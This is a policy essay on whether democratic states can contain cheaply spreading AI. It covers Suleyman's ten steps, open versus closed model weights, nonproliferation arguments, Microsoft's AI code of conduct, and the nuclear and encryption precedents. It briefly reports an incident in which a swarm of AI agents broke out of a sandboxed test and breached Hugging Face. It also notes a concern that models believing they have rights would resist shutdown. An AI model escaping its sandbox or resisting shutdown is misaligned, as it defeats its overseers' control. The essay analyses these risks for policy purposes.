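# Containing fast-spreading AI: what democratic states can do, and why cheap diffusion makes it hard

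## What it means to contain a technology

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), containment means a society's ability to limit, steer and, if necessary, stop a powerful technology as it spreads. The word became popular in this sense through *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, and the writer Michael Bhaskar. They argue that almost every basic technology, from the plough to the telephone, became cheaper and easier to use and then spread everywhere. They expect AI and synthetic biology to do the same, only faster. If they are right about AI, a great many people will end up with abilities that only a handful of companies have today, some of those people will want to do harm, and governments will have to deal with that while staying democratic.

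Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more users and makers, whether or not anyone wanted that. Nonproliferation is policy meant to keep a capability from people who do not yet have it.

### The word and its neighbours

Suleyman and Bhaskar's glossary defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". A longer passage of the book, which Rowe (2025) reprinted for the publisher in *From the Page*, extends this ability to any stage of development or deployment. Elsewhere Suleyman uses the same word for the means, an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms, and the two senses are easy to confuse. It is more useful to ask about the ability, since a society can have it and rarely use it. Aviation counts as contained in this sense, even though planes fly every day, because regulators can ground a type of aircraft.

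A total ban is therefore only the most extreme use of containment. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) wants to keep the technology safe and controlled, with people "capable, at the limit, of saying no". He and Bhaskar doubt that bans would hold, because AI has too much commercial and strategic value for any state or company to give it up alone.

Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend for it, is a separate problem from containment. Even if a developer solved alignment completely and its model refused to help with crime, someone who obtained a copy could retrain it to drop the refusals and pursue their own goals.

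Sandboxing, which isolates a single AI system in a sealed test environment, is also different from containing a technology. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) breached Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, during what OpenAI had set up as an isolated test. Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident* describes the alarm that followed. The sandboxing failed, but a failure of this kind need not give anyone else a copy of the model. A model that behaves perfectly in its sandbox can still be on thousands of private machines a week after launch.

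Suleyman has muddied this himself. NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports a post in which he explains containment as setting boundaries on an AI system and restricting its agency, and he writes in much the same way of superintelligence in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. That is an engineer's containment, and a close relative of sandboxing. The question of what democratic states can do about cheap, fast-spreading AI needs the older, social meaning. (The Cold War meaning is a looser relative. Suleyman borrows the breadth of George Kennan's strategy toward the Soviet Union, and leaves out the adversary.)

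### Weights, and why they travel

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training runs a huge quantity of data through the model and adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. Suleyman notes that leading models went from millions of parameters to trillions in a few years. Training takes enormous amounts of computing, but the trained model is stored as a file.

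A model file with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copying it takes hours at most, leaves the original in place, and produces an identical file. A second uranium centrifuge, by contrast, costs nearly as much as the first and has to be shipped. Running a very large model still takes expensive chips, so someone who has the file can't necessarily use it, though they can rent the chips or wait for a smaller model that does the same job.

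Keeping such a file private is hard even for a careful holder. Meta once offered the weights of its Llama model only to researchers who asked, but the model was circulating online a week later (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*).

Developers today offer models in one of two ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them.

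Whether a developer keeps a model closed or publishes its weights largely determines what a government can later ask it to do. The developer of a closed model can log requests, filter out dangerous ones, and cut off customers who break the rules. If it discovers a flaw, it can replace the model for every user overnight or switch it off. The publisher of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but the old one still works, and anyone who wants the unsafe behaviour has no reason to update. Small teams can also remove the safeguards cheaply, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, and some developers publish weights without any.

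Even closed models are only partly contained, because users find wordings that get around the refusals (a practice known as jailbreaking) and thieves can steal the weights. Open models also have benefits that a democracy should care about, since published weights let outsiders examine a model and keep a few companies from holding all the power over it.

### Two kinds of target

A capability can also spread without anyone copying the original model, if someone else trains a new model that can do the same thing for less money. Locking up the original model's files doesn't prevent this.

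The AI policy researcher Helen Toner builds her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this fact. She distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target concerns the most capable systems at any given date, whatever those systems can do. A policy with a fixed-capability target tries to keep one ability rare.

A proposal from OpenAI is a current example of the frontier kind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported on 30 November that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Only the few companies at the very top would have to do anything. Toner's example of a model that could help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage illustrates the fixed kind. If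 a model is capable enough to do this, it makes no difference whether it is the best in the world or five years out of date.

The best model of the day tends to cost more to build each year, so few groups can build it, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million; two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If prices kept falling tenfold every two years, a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. One estimate and one seller's claim are weak evidence for a trend, and the exact rate matters a great deal for policy. But if prices fall steadily at any rate, a regulator who starts with a few companies to watch ends up with thousands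 of small firms and individuals. By 2024, according to the same paper, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a good-sized piece of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. This never happened with real bombs, but she thinks it does happen with AI, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

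The same policy can therefore be sensible for one target and hopeless for the other. In her view, limits on chip exports might well reduce the number of players who can assemble hundreds of thousands of leading chips, but they will never stop a person from putting eight in a basement. A rule can also shift from one target to the other without anyone amending it. A legal threshold set at a fixed amount of computing catches only giant companies in its first year, but if it stays unchanged for long enough, it catches small ones too. The same would happen to a fixed cap on superintelligence.

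In a footnote, Toner considers the objection that the frontier is what counts after all, because defenders who always have the best models can perhaps hold off attackers using older ones. She grants that this can work to some extent in some cases. It depends on defenders putting protections in place before a capability spreads, in the period she calls an adaptation buffer.

### What a democratic state brings

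Companies can do some of the containment themselves by testing their models and turning away customers. But they cannot search a customer's house, sign a treaty, or stop a competitor from skipping the tests.

A state has several ways to contain a technology. It can send inspectors into data centres, require a licence to sell certain kinds of model, and tax or criminalise risky activities. It can pay for safer software in hospitals and power stations, and hire engineers who understand what they are regulating. Its police, armed forces and public health services can defend people against attacks that were not prevented. It can also sign treaties that bind itself and other states. Suleyman wants governments to use more of these powers than they do. In a review of his book, Mitcham and Fuchs quote his call for governments to get "back to building real technology".

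Suleyman and Bhaskar ground these powers in what they call the grand bargain, in which citizens accept the state's monopoly on the use of force and in return expect order, public services and protection from the harmful side effects of new technology. Democracies also limit how the state uses these powers. Inspectors need statutory authority and often a warrant, a company that loses its licence can go to court, the accused get a trial, and voters can remove the government. These limits slow the state down. Financial Express reports that in September 2026 Suleyman described regulation to CNBC as a normal sequence in which standards bodies bring together industry, the public, consumer protection and Congress. That is a fair description of how democracies made other products safe, but the process usually takes years, and open-weight developers can match a closed model in months.

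Suleyman's statement of the problem includes these limits. In the book's first chapter, he says that nobody yet has a plan for "how the safeguards and affordances of the democratic nation-state can be maintained". *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), an excerpt published with the book, has a longer version that adds "critical to managing these technologies and yet threatened by them". He does not explain "affordances" there. Designers use the word for what an object lets a person do, so a natural reading is that the safeguards are courts, elections and rights, and the affordances are what a working state makes possible for its citizens and itself.

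Suleyman asks how democratic safeguards can be "maintained", so that a society still has them after containing AI, rather than how to use them against AI. A government that kept dangerous AI rare by reading everyone's messages would fail his test. He and Bhaskar name a drift into constant surveillance of everyone as one of two bad outcomes, the other being to let everything spread and accept the catastrophe. Noema's *Containing AI In Open Societies* quotes his summary of the task, which calls for "sufficient legitimate political power" and so makes legitimacy an important condition.

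States also have mixed motives, since every government wants both to be at the technological frontier, for pride and security, and to keep the technology under control. Suleyman concedes that these aims "point in opposing directions" and doesn't claim to have resolved the conflict.

### Where a state can act

Between a chip factory and the victim of an attack there are several places at which a government can step in.

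1. Chips. Training a frontier model takes vast numbers of specialised processors, and few firms can make them. A speaker in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion mentions the lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) from the Netherlands and the chip plants of Taiwan. A step that so few actors control is a chokepoint.
2. Developers. The companies that train the largest models are few and have known addresses. A state can license them, inspect them and make them test.
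3. Release. Somebody decides who gets a new model and in what form: selected partners first, paying customers, or the whole world.
4. Weights. Before publication a state can insist on good security for the file, or restrict its export. After publication there is very little left to do.
5. Physical materials. A person who wants to make a virus needs more than advice. He needs DNA, and probably has to order it from a company that can check the order.
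6. Everyone. Hospitals can keep backups, utilities can repair their software, and the public can have vaccines.

Bernardi and colleagues divide a similar chain into two parts. Measures at the first four places change which capabilities exist and who gets them. The rest, which they call adaptation, reduce the damage without changing how AI spreads. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff. The company can make the staff's names and addresses harder to find, so that he has trouble starting. It can train people to recognise the emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that whatever he steals misleads the buyer. The company can do all this without knowing which model he used or where he got it.

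The number of people a state has to deal with mostly grows along the chain, from a few chipmakers to the entire population. The exception is the fifth place, where carrying out a written plan requires physical goods, which relatively few suppliers sell. Cyberattacks don't depend on a small group of suppliers in this way, which is one reason to expect containment to go differently for hacking than for biology. At the last place, a state can protect everyone or watch everyone, and these are very different approaches.

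To judge any measure along the chain, it helps to ask what the state can see, what it can stop and for how long, and how much the measure would restrict the liberty of people who have done nothing wrong.

If a rule requires a model with advanced knowledge of viruses to stay closed, the developer can see every request, and so can the state, through the developer and under whatever legal conditions apply. A single suspicious customer can be stopped without affecting the others. Once someone publishes an equally good open-weight model, the rule still binds the developer but protects hardly anybody. The rule also affects liberty, because a private firm holds a record of what its customers asked, and the filter that turns away a would-be terrorist will also turn away some students and some scientists working on a cure.

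## Mustafa Suleyman's ten steps toward containment

Suleyman sets out his ten steps in the final chapter of *The Coming Wave*. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs estimate in *AI's Wave*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that three quarters of the book supports the view that nobody can contain AI and synthetic biology. The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the second-to-last "Containment Must Be Possible". Readers who find the early chapters convincing will need a lot of persuading that containment is possible.

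### Why he expects containment to fail

He and Bhaskar don't set their argument out as premises. If one does it for them, it goes roughly like this:

1. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and then they spread to everyone.
2. AI and synthetic biology will do the same, and four of their features make them harder to control than earlier technologies.
3. Controlling them takes strong and trusted states, but they arrive when states are already weak, and they weaken states further.
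4. Without control, somebody will eventually cause a catastrophe, through malice or by accident.
5. A government could try to prevent this by watching everyone, which would end liberal democracy, or by halting development, which would cost societies the growth, medicine and energy they need.
6. Societies therefore have to find some way to control the technology that avoids catastrophe, surveillance and stagnation.

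Suleyman relies on history to argue that technologies spread. In *Containment for AI* he notes that Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after he invented his automobile, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion combustion engines. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because he picks them from "foundational" technologies, a label that excludes technologies that failed to spread, such as the airship. This hardly matters for AI, though, since it has already begun to spread.

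Suleyman includes planes in his list of inventions that went everywhere, but in a 2023 interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he also cited aircraft as an example of successful containment through very strict licensing. Both claims are true. Planes are widespread, but an airliner needs a runway and a large manufacturer, so a state can find whoever operates one. A file of model weights needs neither and is easy to hide.

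The four features that Suleyman and Bhaskar describe are asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy. Asymmetry means a small group can do damage that once took an army or a whole industry. Regulators usually watch the biggest players, but the danger may come from someone too small for them to notice. Hyper-evolution means the technology improves through very fast cycles of trial and error, so a law can be out of date before it takes effect.

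Omni-use means one system can serve almost any purpose. A program that diagnoses diseases might also help to design one, and a government can't ban the harmful use without hindering the useful one. Autonomy means systems increasingly act without a person directing each step. Their makers find it harder to predict what they will do, and the threat of prison may not deter a harmful act if no person is involved at the decisive moment.

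Some of these features matter more than others. Electricity is about as general as AI, and societies regulate it tolerably well at the power station, the socket and the appliance. Asymmetry is the most worrying, but the danger depends on the defence as well as the attack. A lone criminal with a capable model is much less dangerous to a hospital that has already used a similar model to find and fix flaws in its software.

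Suleyman explains the book's pessimism about states more clearly in *The AI Power Paradox*, a Foreign Affairs essay he wrote with the political scientist Ian Bremmer (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023). They observe that, outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do and who may use them. If these companies lost that control, it would pass to many smaller developers rather than to governments. The European Union took a decade or more to make rules for older digital technologies, and AI is developing faster. AI could also weaken democracies directly, for example through disinformation, making it harder for them to pass laws about AI. The paradox of the title is that the speed of AI's development makes new rules both necessary and harder to write.

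Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book for Diplomatic Courier, describes where Suleyman thinks this might lead. Some countries could become technologically advanced dictatorships, while some democracies become hollow and ineffective. Others could undergo "Hezbollahization", in which groups within a country acquire powerful technology and nobody is really in charge. Huminski finds this last idea a bit fanciful. He accepts that halting all progress isn't feasible.

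### The ten steps

Suleyman pictures the steps as concentric circles, with a fairly small number of engineers involved in the innermost and everybody involved in the outer ones. The last column of the table is a judgement about diffusion that does not come from the book.

| Step | Who acts | Mechanism | Does it work with thousands of holders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Researchers and developers, with public money | An "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety, a minimum share of company research budgets, a reliable off switch | In part. Anyone can adopt a safety method, but a hostile holder can remove it, and an off switch reaches only the machines its owner controls |
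| Audits | Independent testers and regulators | Access to models, deliberate attacks on them to find faults, checks that safety measures work | Poorly. Auditors need to know who has a model and get permission or legal power to examine it |
| Choke points | States and companies that control chips and cloud computing | Restricting supplies in order to buy time | For a while at the frontier, hardly at all for models that run on hardware people already own |
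| Makers | Engineers, including critics who join them | Building controls in from the start and taking responsibility for proving safety | Only among makers who choose to |
| Businesses | Founders, boards and investors | Company structures that combine profit with a social purpose | Poorly. A single company or hobbyist can ignore the example |
| Governments | Ministries, regulators and legislatures | Licences, engineers on the public payroll, records of harm, taxes on capital and automation, retraining | Licences work poorly. Expertise, records and retraining still help |
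| Alliances | States acting together | A treaty like those on nuclear weapons, and an international AI Audit Authority | Only if nearly every state joins and can enforce the rules at home |
| Culture | Researchers and companies | Admitting failures openly so that others can learn from them | Among the willing |
| Movements | The public | Political pressure on companies and governments | It can change laws, but an anonymous user feels no pressure |
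| The narrow path | Everyone, indefinitely | Making the other nine measures reinforce each other | It depends on the rest |

Most of these measures work only on people the state can identify and locate, so as capable models spread, auditors and licensing offices would oversee a shrinking share of the people who have them.

Suleyman is realistic about choke points. Mitcham and Fuchs quote him as saying that the wave can be slowed "for some period of time and in some areas". Choke points are meant to gain time, and much then depends on how people use it. Suleyman is partly inspired by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who wants to delay, detect, and defend against biological threats. Defence is the part of Esvelt's scheme that works no matter who holds the technology, but Suleyman doesn't give it its own step. He includes it under technical safety and as something that choke points allow time for.

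Suleyman's proposal for businesses has little track record so far, and some of it comes from his own companies. He wanted DeepMind to consider ethics and safety alongside profit, and Google bought it in 2014. His next company, Inflection AI, was a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a social purpose. He told Axios in 2023 that he and his peers had set up such structures to experiment with incentives. By the following year he was working for Microsoft, an ordinary listed company. This doesn't prove the idea wrong, but it suggests that good intentions at a company's founding are a weak form of control.

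### What he added in Foreign Affairs

Suleyman's essay with Bremmer is more specific than the book about institutions and blunter about diffusion. Open-source teams took about three years to match GPT-3 with models that were less than a sixtieth of its size and cost one-sixtieth as much to run. Bremmer and Suleyman expected free versions of later models to arrive two or three years after the expensive originals, which now looks slow. They also concede that controlling chips does little once someone has trained a model, since running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

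They propose three international bodies. The first would establish facts and advise governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The second would manage the rivalry between the United States and China through arms-control methods, including checks on advanced chips and data centres. The third, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would respond to crises, modelled on the board that central banks and finance ministries use to monitor the global financial system. Technology companies would help make the rules, since no agreement could work without them, but states would keep a final veto.

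The stability board is Suleyman's most direct answer to open-weight models. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous one, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so, and the essay accepts that this means a degree of online censorship. Suleyman was hopeful about enforcement, telling Axios that even for open-source models the internet is "quite a well-policed environment". Film and music companies have spent decades trying to remove pirated copies, which suggests enforcement may be harder than he expects. A takedown would keep the model off the large hosting sites, and casual users might never find it. But it would do little against a determined group or anyone who downloaded the file on the first day, and these are the people the board would most need to stop.

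Suleyman returned to the subject alone in January 2024 with *Containment for AI*. He borrows the breadth of Kennan's strategy, combining laws, treaties, company culture and public pressure to achieve a balance of power "between humans and their tools". But the Soviet Union had borders and a government that American diplomats could threaten or bargain with, whereas no one can negotiate on behalf of all AI users. Kennan's example therefore supports the case for a long and many-sided effort, but gives little reason to expect this one to succeed.

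Suleyman says containment must both check the spread of AI and deal with the consequences of whatever spreads anyway. In the same sentence, he lists guaranteed access to advanced systems and licensing regimes among the measures a society must adopt. These are in some tension, since licensing narrows the access that the guarantee is meant to widen. A country could do both by offering powerful models to everyone through closed services while restricting who may hold the weights, but Suleyman doesn't discuss how that would work.

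### What the reviewers object to

Mitcham and Fuchs take the danger seriously but find many of the remedies "deeply naive and unrealistic". Their main example is the proposed Apollo program for AI safety. They cite the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could put a man on the moon couldn't lift people out of poverty in its own cities. Reaching the moon was a hard engineering problem with a clear goal, while poverty involves many people with conflicting interests, who may not even agree on what a solution would look like. Mitcham and Fuchs think international AI safety is the same kind of problem as poverty.

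They are right about much of it, but some safety research does resemble the moon programme. Experiments can partly answer whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and money would help. Getting every developer in every country to act on the answer resembles the problem of poverty, and research funding doesn't solve it.

The reviewers also ask who would carry out these steps. Suleyman writes constantly of what "we" must do, but "we" can mean the authors, engineers, the West or all of humanity. He admits that no such group exists and appeals to movements to help build one. The reviewers doubt that Europe or the United States could lead the world to common rules, and they wonder whether Suleyman is guilty of "pessimism aversion", his own term for looking away from bad news about technology. They acknowledge, however, that early attempts at AI legislation in Europe and America resemble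 parts of his programme.

Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood, reviewing Suleyman and Bhaskar's book for Joint Force Quarterly in 2025, accept its diagnosis but think it relies too heavily on the nation-state. If almost anyone can eventually use American or Chinese advances, no single state can contain them, and states that compete with each other will not try very hard. Containment would then require countries to give up some of their sovereignty. This criticism is a little unfair to a book that devotes one of its ten steps to alliances. A treaty that binds every country would also be harder to get than national laws, which are already difficult to pass.

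Huminski mostly likes the ten steps but doubts that politicians will take them. When he wrote, in October 2023, the US Congress could barely pass a budget and the House had no Speaker. He thought a worldwide convention on AI weapons very unlikely. He suggests in Diplomatic Courier that, in practice, societies may be able to contain only the damage that AI causes. That goal would be much smaller than Suleyman's but more achievable, because a state can repair its hospitals' software without the agreement of every developer in the world.

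Suleyman responds to such doubts by saying that none of his measures is enough by itself. In *Containment for AI* he calls regulation, technical safety and new forms of governance and accountability "necessary—but not sufficient", and he describes containment as a whole as only a first step. In the book, he argues that societies have to keep to the narrow path forever and that one mistake could be fatal.

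The programme's chance of success depends on whether all ten measures have to work. Suppose each has a four-in-five chance of working, independently of the others. If a single failure makes the whole programme fail, it has only about an 11 per cent chance of success. If the measures instead work as a series of filters, and each stops half of the attempts at misuse that reach it, only about one attempt in a thousand gets past all ten.

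Suleyman seems to want the steps to work like a series of filters, since he speaks of measures that reinforce each other. But he and Bremmer argue that AI governance has to hold everywhere, like a chain, because a single loophole or defector can make containment fail. This may well be right for the worst cases, such as an engineered pandemic, where even one successful attempt is too many.

Filters also help this much only if they fail for different reasons, and several of the ten steps would fail for the same reason. When somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model, audits, licences, corporate purpose and chip restrictions all become much less effective at controlling that model at once, but vaccines and repaired software still protect people. A programme with fewer steps and more of these defences might work better than the full ten.

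### Possible, or only needed?

"Containment must be possible" can mean either that there is good reason to believe containment is possible or that the alternatives are too terrible to accept. The book's argument supports the second reading. If catastrophe, surveillance and stagnation are all bad, societies should look hard for another way, but that doesn't show that one exists.

To show that containment is possible, Suleyman would need a precedent in which a society kept control of something powerful, cheap and easy to copy. Aviation and nuclear weapons are neither cheap nor easy to copy, and he counts nuclear weapons as "a very partial and uneasy exception" to the rule that technologies spread. The ten steps describe what people could try, but the book has little evidence of how well they would work together.

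History shows that technologies usually spread when nobody makes a sustained effort to stop them, but the opening chapters don't prove that containment is impossible. Suleyman himself calls uncontrolled spread a default, and a default can change. Containment also comes in degrees. A society that delays a dangerous capability by two years and uses the time to protect itself is better off, even if the capability eventually spreads. The book makes a good case that containment is needed but leaves open how much is achievable.

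### From society to the system

Suleyman's recent statements mostly concern containment in the engineer's sense. In 2024 he wrote that containment didn't mean putting AI in a sealed box, except for a few things such as rogue malware and engineered pathogens. By November 2025 he was leading a new superintelligence team at Microsoft, and in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI, he explained "contain" as "secure and control" and applied it to a system that keeps getting smarter than the people who made it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its control. In a later interview that TecnoAndroid summarised, he also wanted limits on the tools a system can use.

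Microsoft turned this idea into rules in September 2026, when it published a draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets out how the company will train its models and how they should behave. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes two sets of rules that neither business customers nor individual users can override. The Absolute Constraints forbid help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and mass surveillance of civilians, among other things. The Human Control Requirements require a model to let people interrupt it, correct it or shut it down. They also forbid it from setting its own goals, giving itself more access, hiding its actions from auditors or continuing to work after its authorisation runs out.

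If a model can complete a task only by breaking a rule, it should fail the task. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that Microsoft accepts a narrower system in return for keeping control. These are still intentions, since Microsoft had not trained any of its current models on the Code when it published the draft, and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

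There are good reasons for the change of emphasis, but most of the diffusion problem remains. Autonomy was always one of the book's four features, and the attack on Hugging Face had just shown what a large group of agents could do outside its test environment. A company can also restrict its own models without waiting for a treaty. But according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, the Code applies only to Microsoft's in-house MAI models. Its ban on helping with weapons can prevent misuse when people reach those models through Microsoft or a customer who follows the rules, but it has no effect on someone who downloads another company's weights and removes the refusals.

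Narrower systems don't obviously help with this either. In his 2025 essay, Suleyman argues that superintelligence limited to one field, such as medicine, would be easier to contain. That is plausible if the worry is a system that escapes human control. But someone planning a biological attack mainly needs a model that is good at biology. If the narrow model is also smaller, it will be cheaper to copy and run.

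Suleyman's 2025 essay says that every laboratory, start-up and government will have to keep containing and aligning AI forever, "before we even deal with the bad actors and the crazy garage tinkerers". He adds that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer about safety, then turns to the kind of AI Microsoft wants to build. He also admits that less safe models might develop faster than restrained ones, a problem no single company can solve. In *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), an interview about the Code, he called for the leading laboratories to coordinate and said this would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. Such disclosure would help outsiders understand the most advanced models, but it would reveal much less about who is using last year's capabilities.

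Suleyman thinks a model trained to believe it has rights would be harder to switch off, though he presents this as a hypothesis that experiments should test. *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported his most drastic proposal in November. He said in a post that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call on everyone to stop developing AI until they could design it out. He and Bremmer had explained in 2023 why Washington and Beijing would regard even a pause as unilateral disarmament. A worldwide stop would also have to include small developers whom no government has identified, and the ten steps don't provide a way to find them.

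## Nuclear weapons and strong encryption: two earlier attempts

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for containing AI, and even Suleyman counts them as a partial exception to his rule that technologies spread. A less familiar precedent is strong encryption, software that scrambles a message so well that nobody can read it without the right key. In the 1990s the United States tried and failed to keep it from spreading. AI has something in common with both nuclear weapons, which need material that is very hard to make, and encryption programs, which anyone can copy for free.

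### Counting nuclear material

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to acquire such weapons and accept inspections to verify this. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and every member agrees to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

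The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state without nuclear weapons has to declare its nuclear material and keep accounts of it, and the inspectors check those accounts against what they find. They count fuel assemblies, take samples, put seals on containers and review footage from surveillance cameras. They also receive the design of each facility, so they know where material could leave it.

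This works because a bomb requires a minimum amount of physical material. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which can't sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bomb-maker must raise the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, or else make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

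The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into parts for a bomb, and uses these estimates to decide how often to inspect it. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three months to a year.

Even honest accounts of nuclear material contain errors. Suppose a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within one per cent. Its managers could remove 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb, and the loss might look like an ordinary measurement error. Seals and cameras make this harder, but the IAEA accepts that it can't give absolute assurance. It tries to make early detection likely enough to deter states from cheating.

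A more serious weakness was that inspectors mostly checked the sites that governments declared to them. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency adopted a model for an additional agreement, under which states disclose more about their nuclear industries, including uranium mines, and let inspectors visit more places.

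These controls restrict ordinary people's liberty very little. Inspections apply to governments and a small number of nuclear companies, and private citizens aren't inspected because they don't keep plutonium.

### Where the nuclear system failed

Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads between them in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). They are the original five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists India, Pakistan and Israel as the notable countries outside the treaty. In those three, the IAEA inspects only the facilities and materials that each country has agreed to, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

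Nine nuclear-armed countries is far fewer than people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason, since some countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead.

The worst known leak of nuclear technology began in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan from his job at a Dutch supplier to a European enrichment consortium. After helping Pakistan enrich uranium, he sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen and workshops in several countries. His network collapsed after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in 2003. Libya had also obtained a warhead design, but it had no working enrichment plant, so the design was of little use.

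North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, which any member may do with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It tested a bomb in 2006, and SIPRI estimates that it now has around 60 warheads. The inspectors had found evidence of cheating 14 years before the test, but other governments couldn't agree on a way to stop it, or weren't willing to make the sacrifices that stopping it would have required.

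The system looks weaker today than it did in the 1990s. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* reports that the United States criticised Iran for keeping inspectors out of nuclear sites bombed in 2025, while Iran blamed the United States and its allies for the deadlock. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses in *The fault lines that persist six months on*.

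### Encryption as a munition

At the start of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. It was on the munitions list, along with tanks and missiles, and nobody could export it without a licence from the State Department. The government wanted foreigners to keep using codes its intelligence agencies could break. Within the United States, Americans could use whatever encryption they liked.

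The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, which is a string of ones and zeros. Each extra digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export software with keys of up to 40 bits, but a mass-market product with longer keys had little chance of a licence. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took about eight days to break a message encrypted by the weaker version.

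In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed allowing stronger encryption as long as the police could decrypt it. The National Security Agency had designed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a code that unlocked the chip, and police with legal authorisation could obtain both halves and listen. Buying the chip was voluntary, but officials hoped that government orders would make it the standard. Very few people wanted a telephone that the American government could unlock, and foreign customers had even less reason to want one. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while making the police's access useless. The government soon abandoned the chip.

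By then anyone with a home computer could get strong encryption for free. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program, in 1991. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. The government opened a criminal investigation into Zimmermann under the Arms Export Control Act, a case the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Prosecutors dropped it in 1996, after three years, without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code as a book. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so someone in Europe could buy a copy, scan the pages and have a working program. Protesters also printed encryption code on T-shirts.

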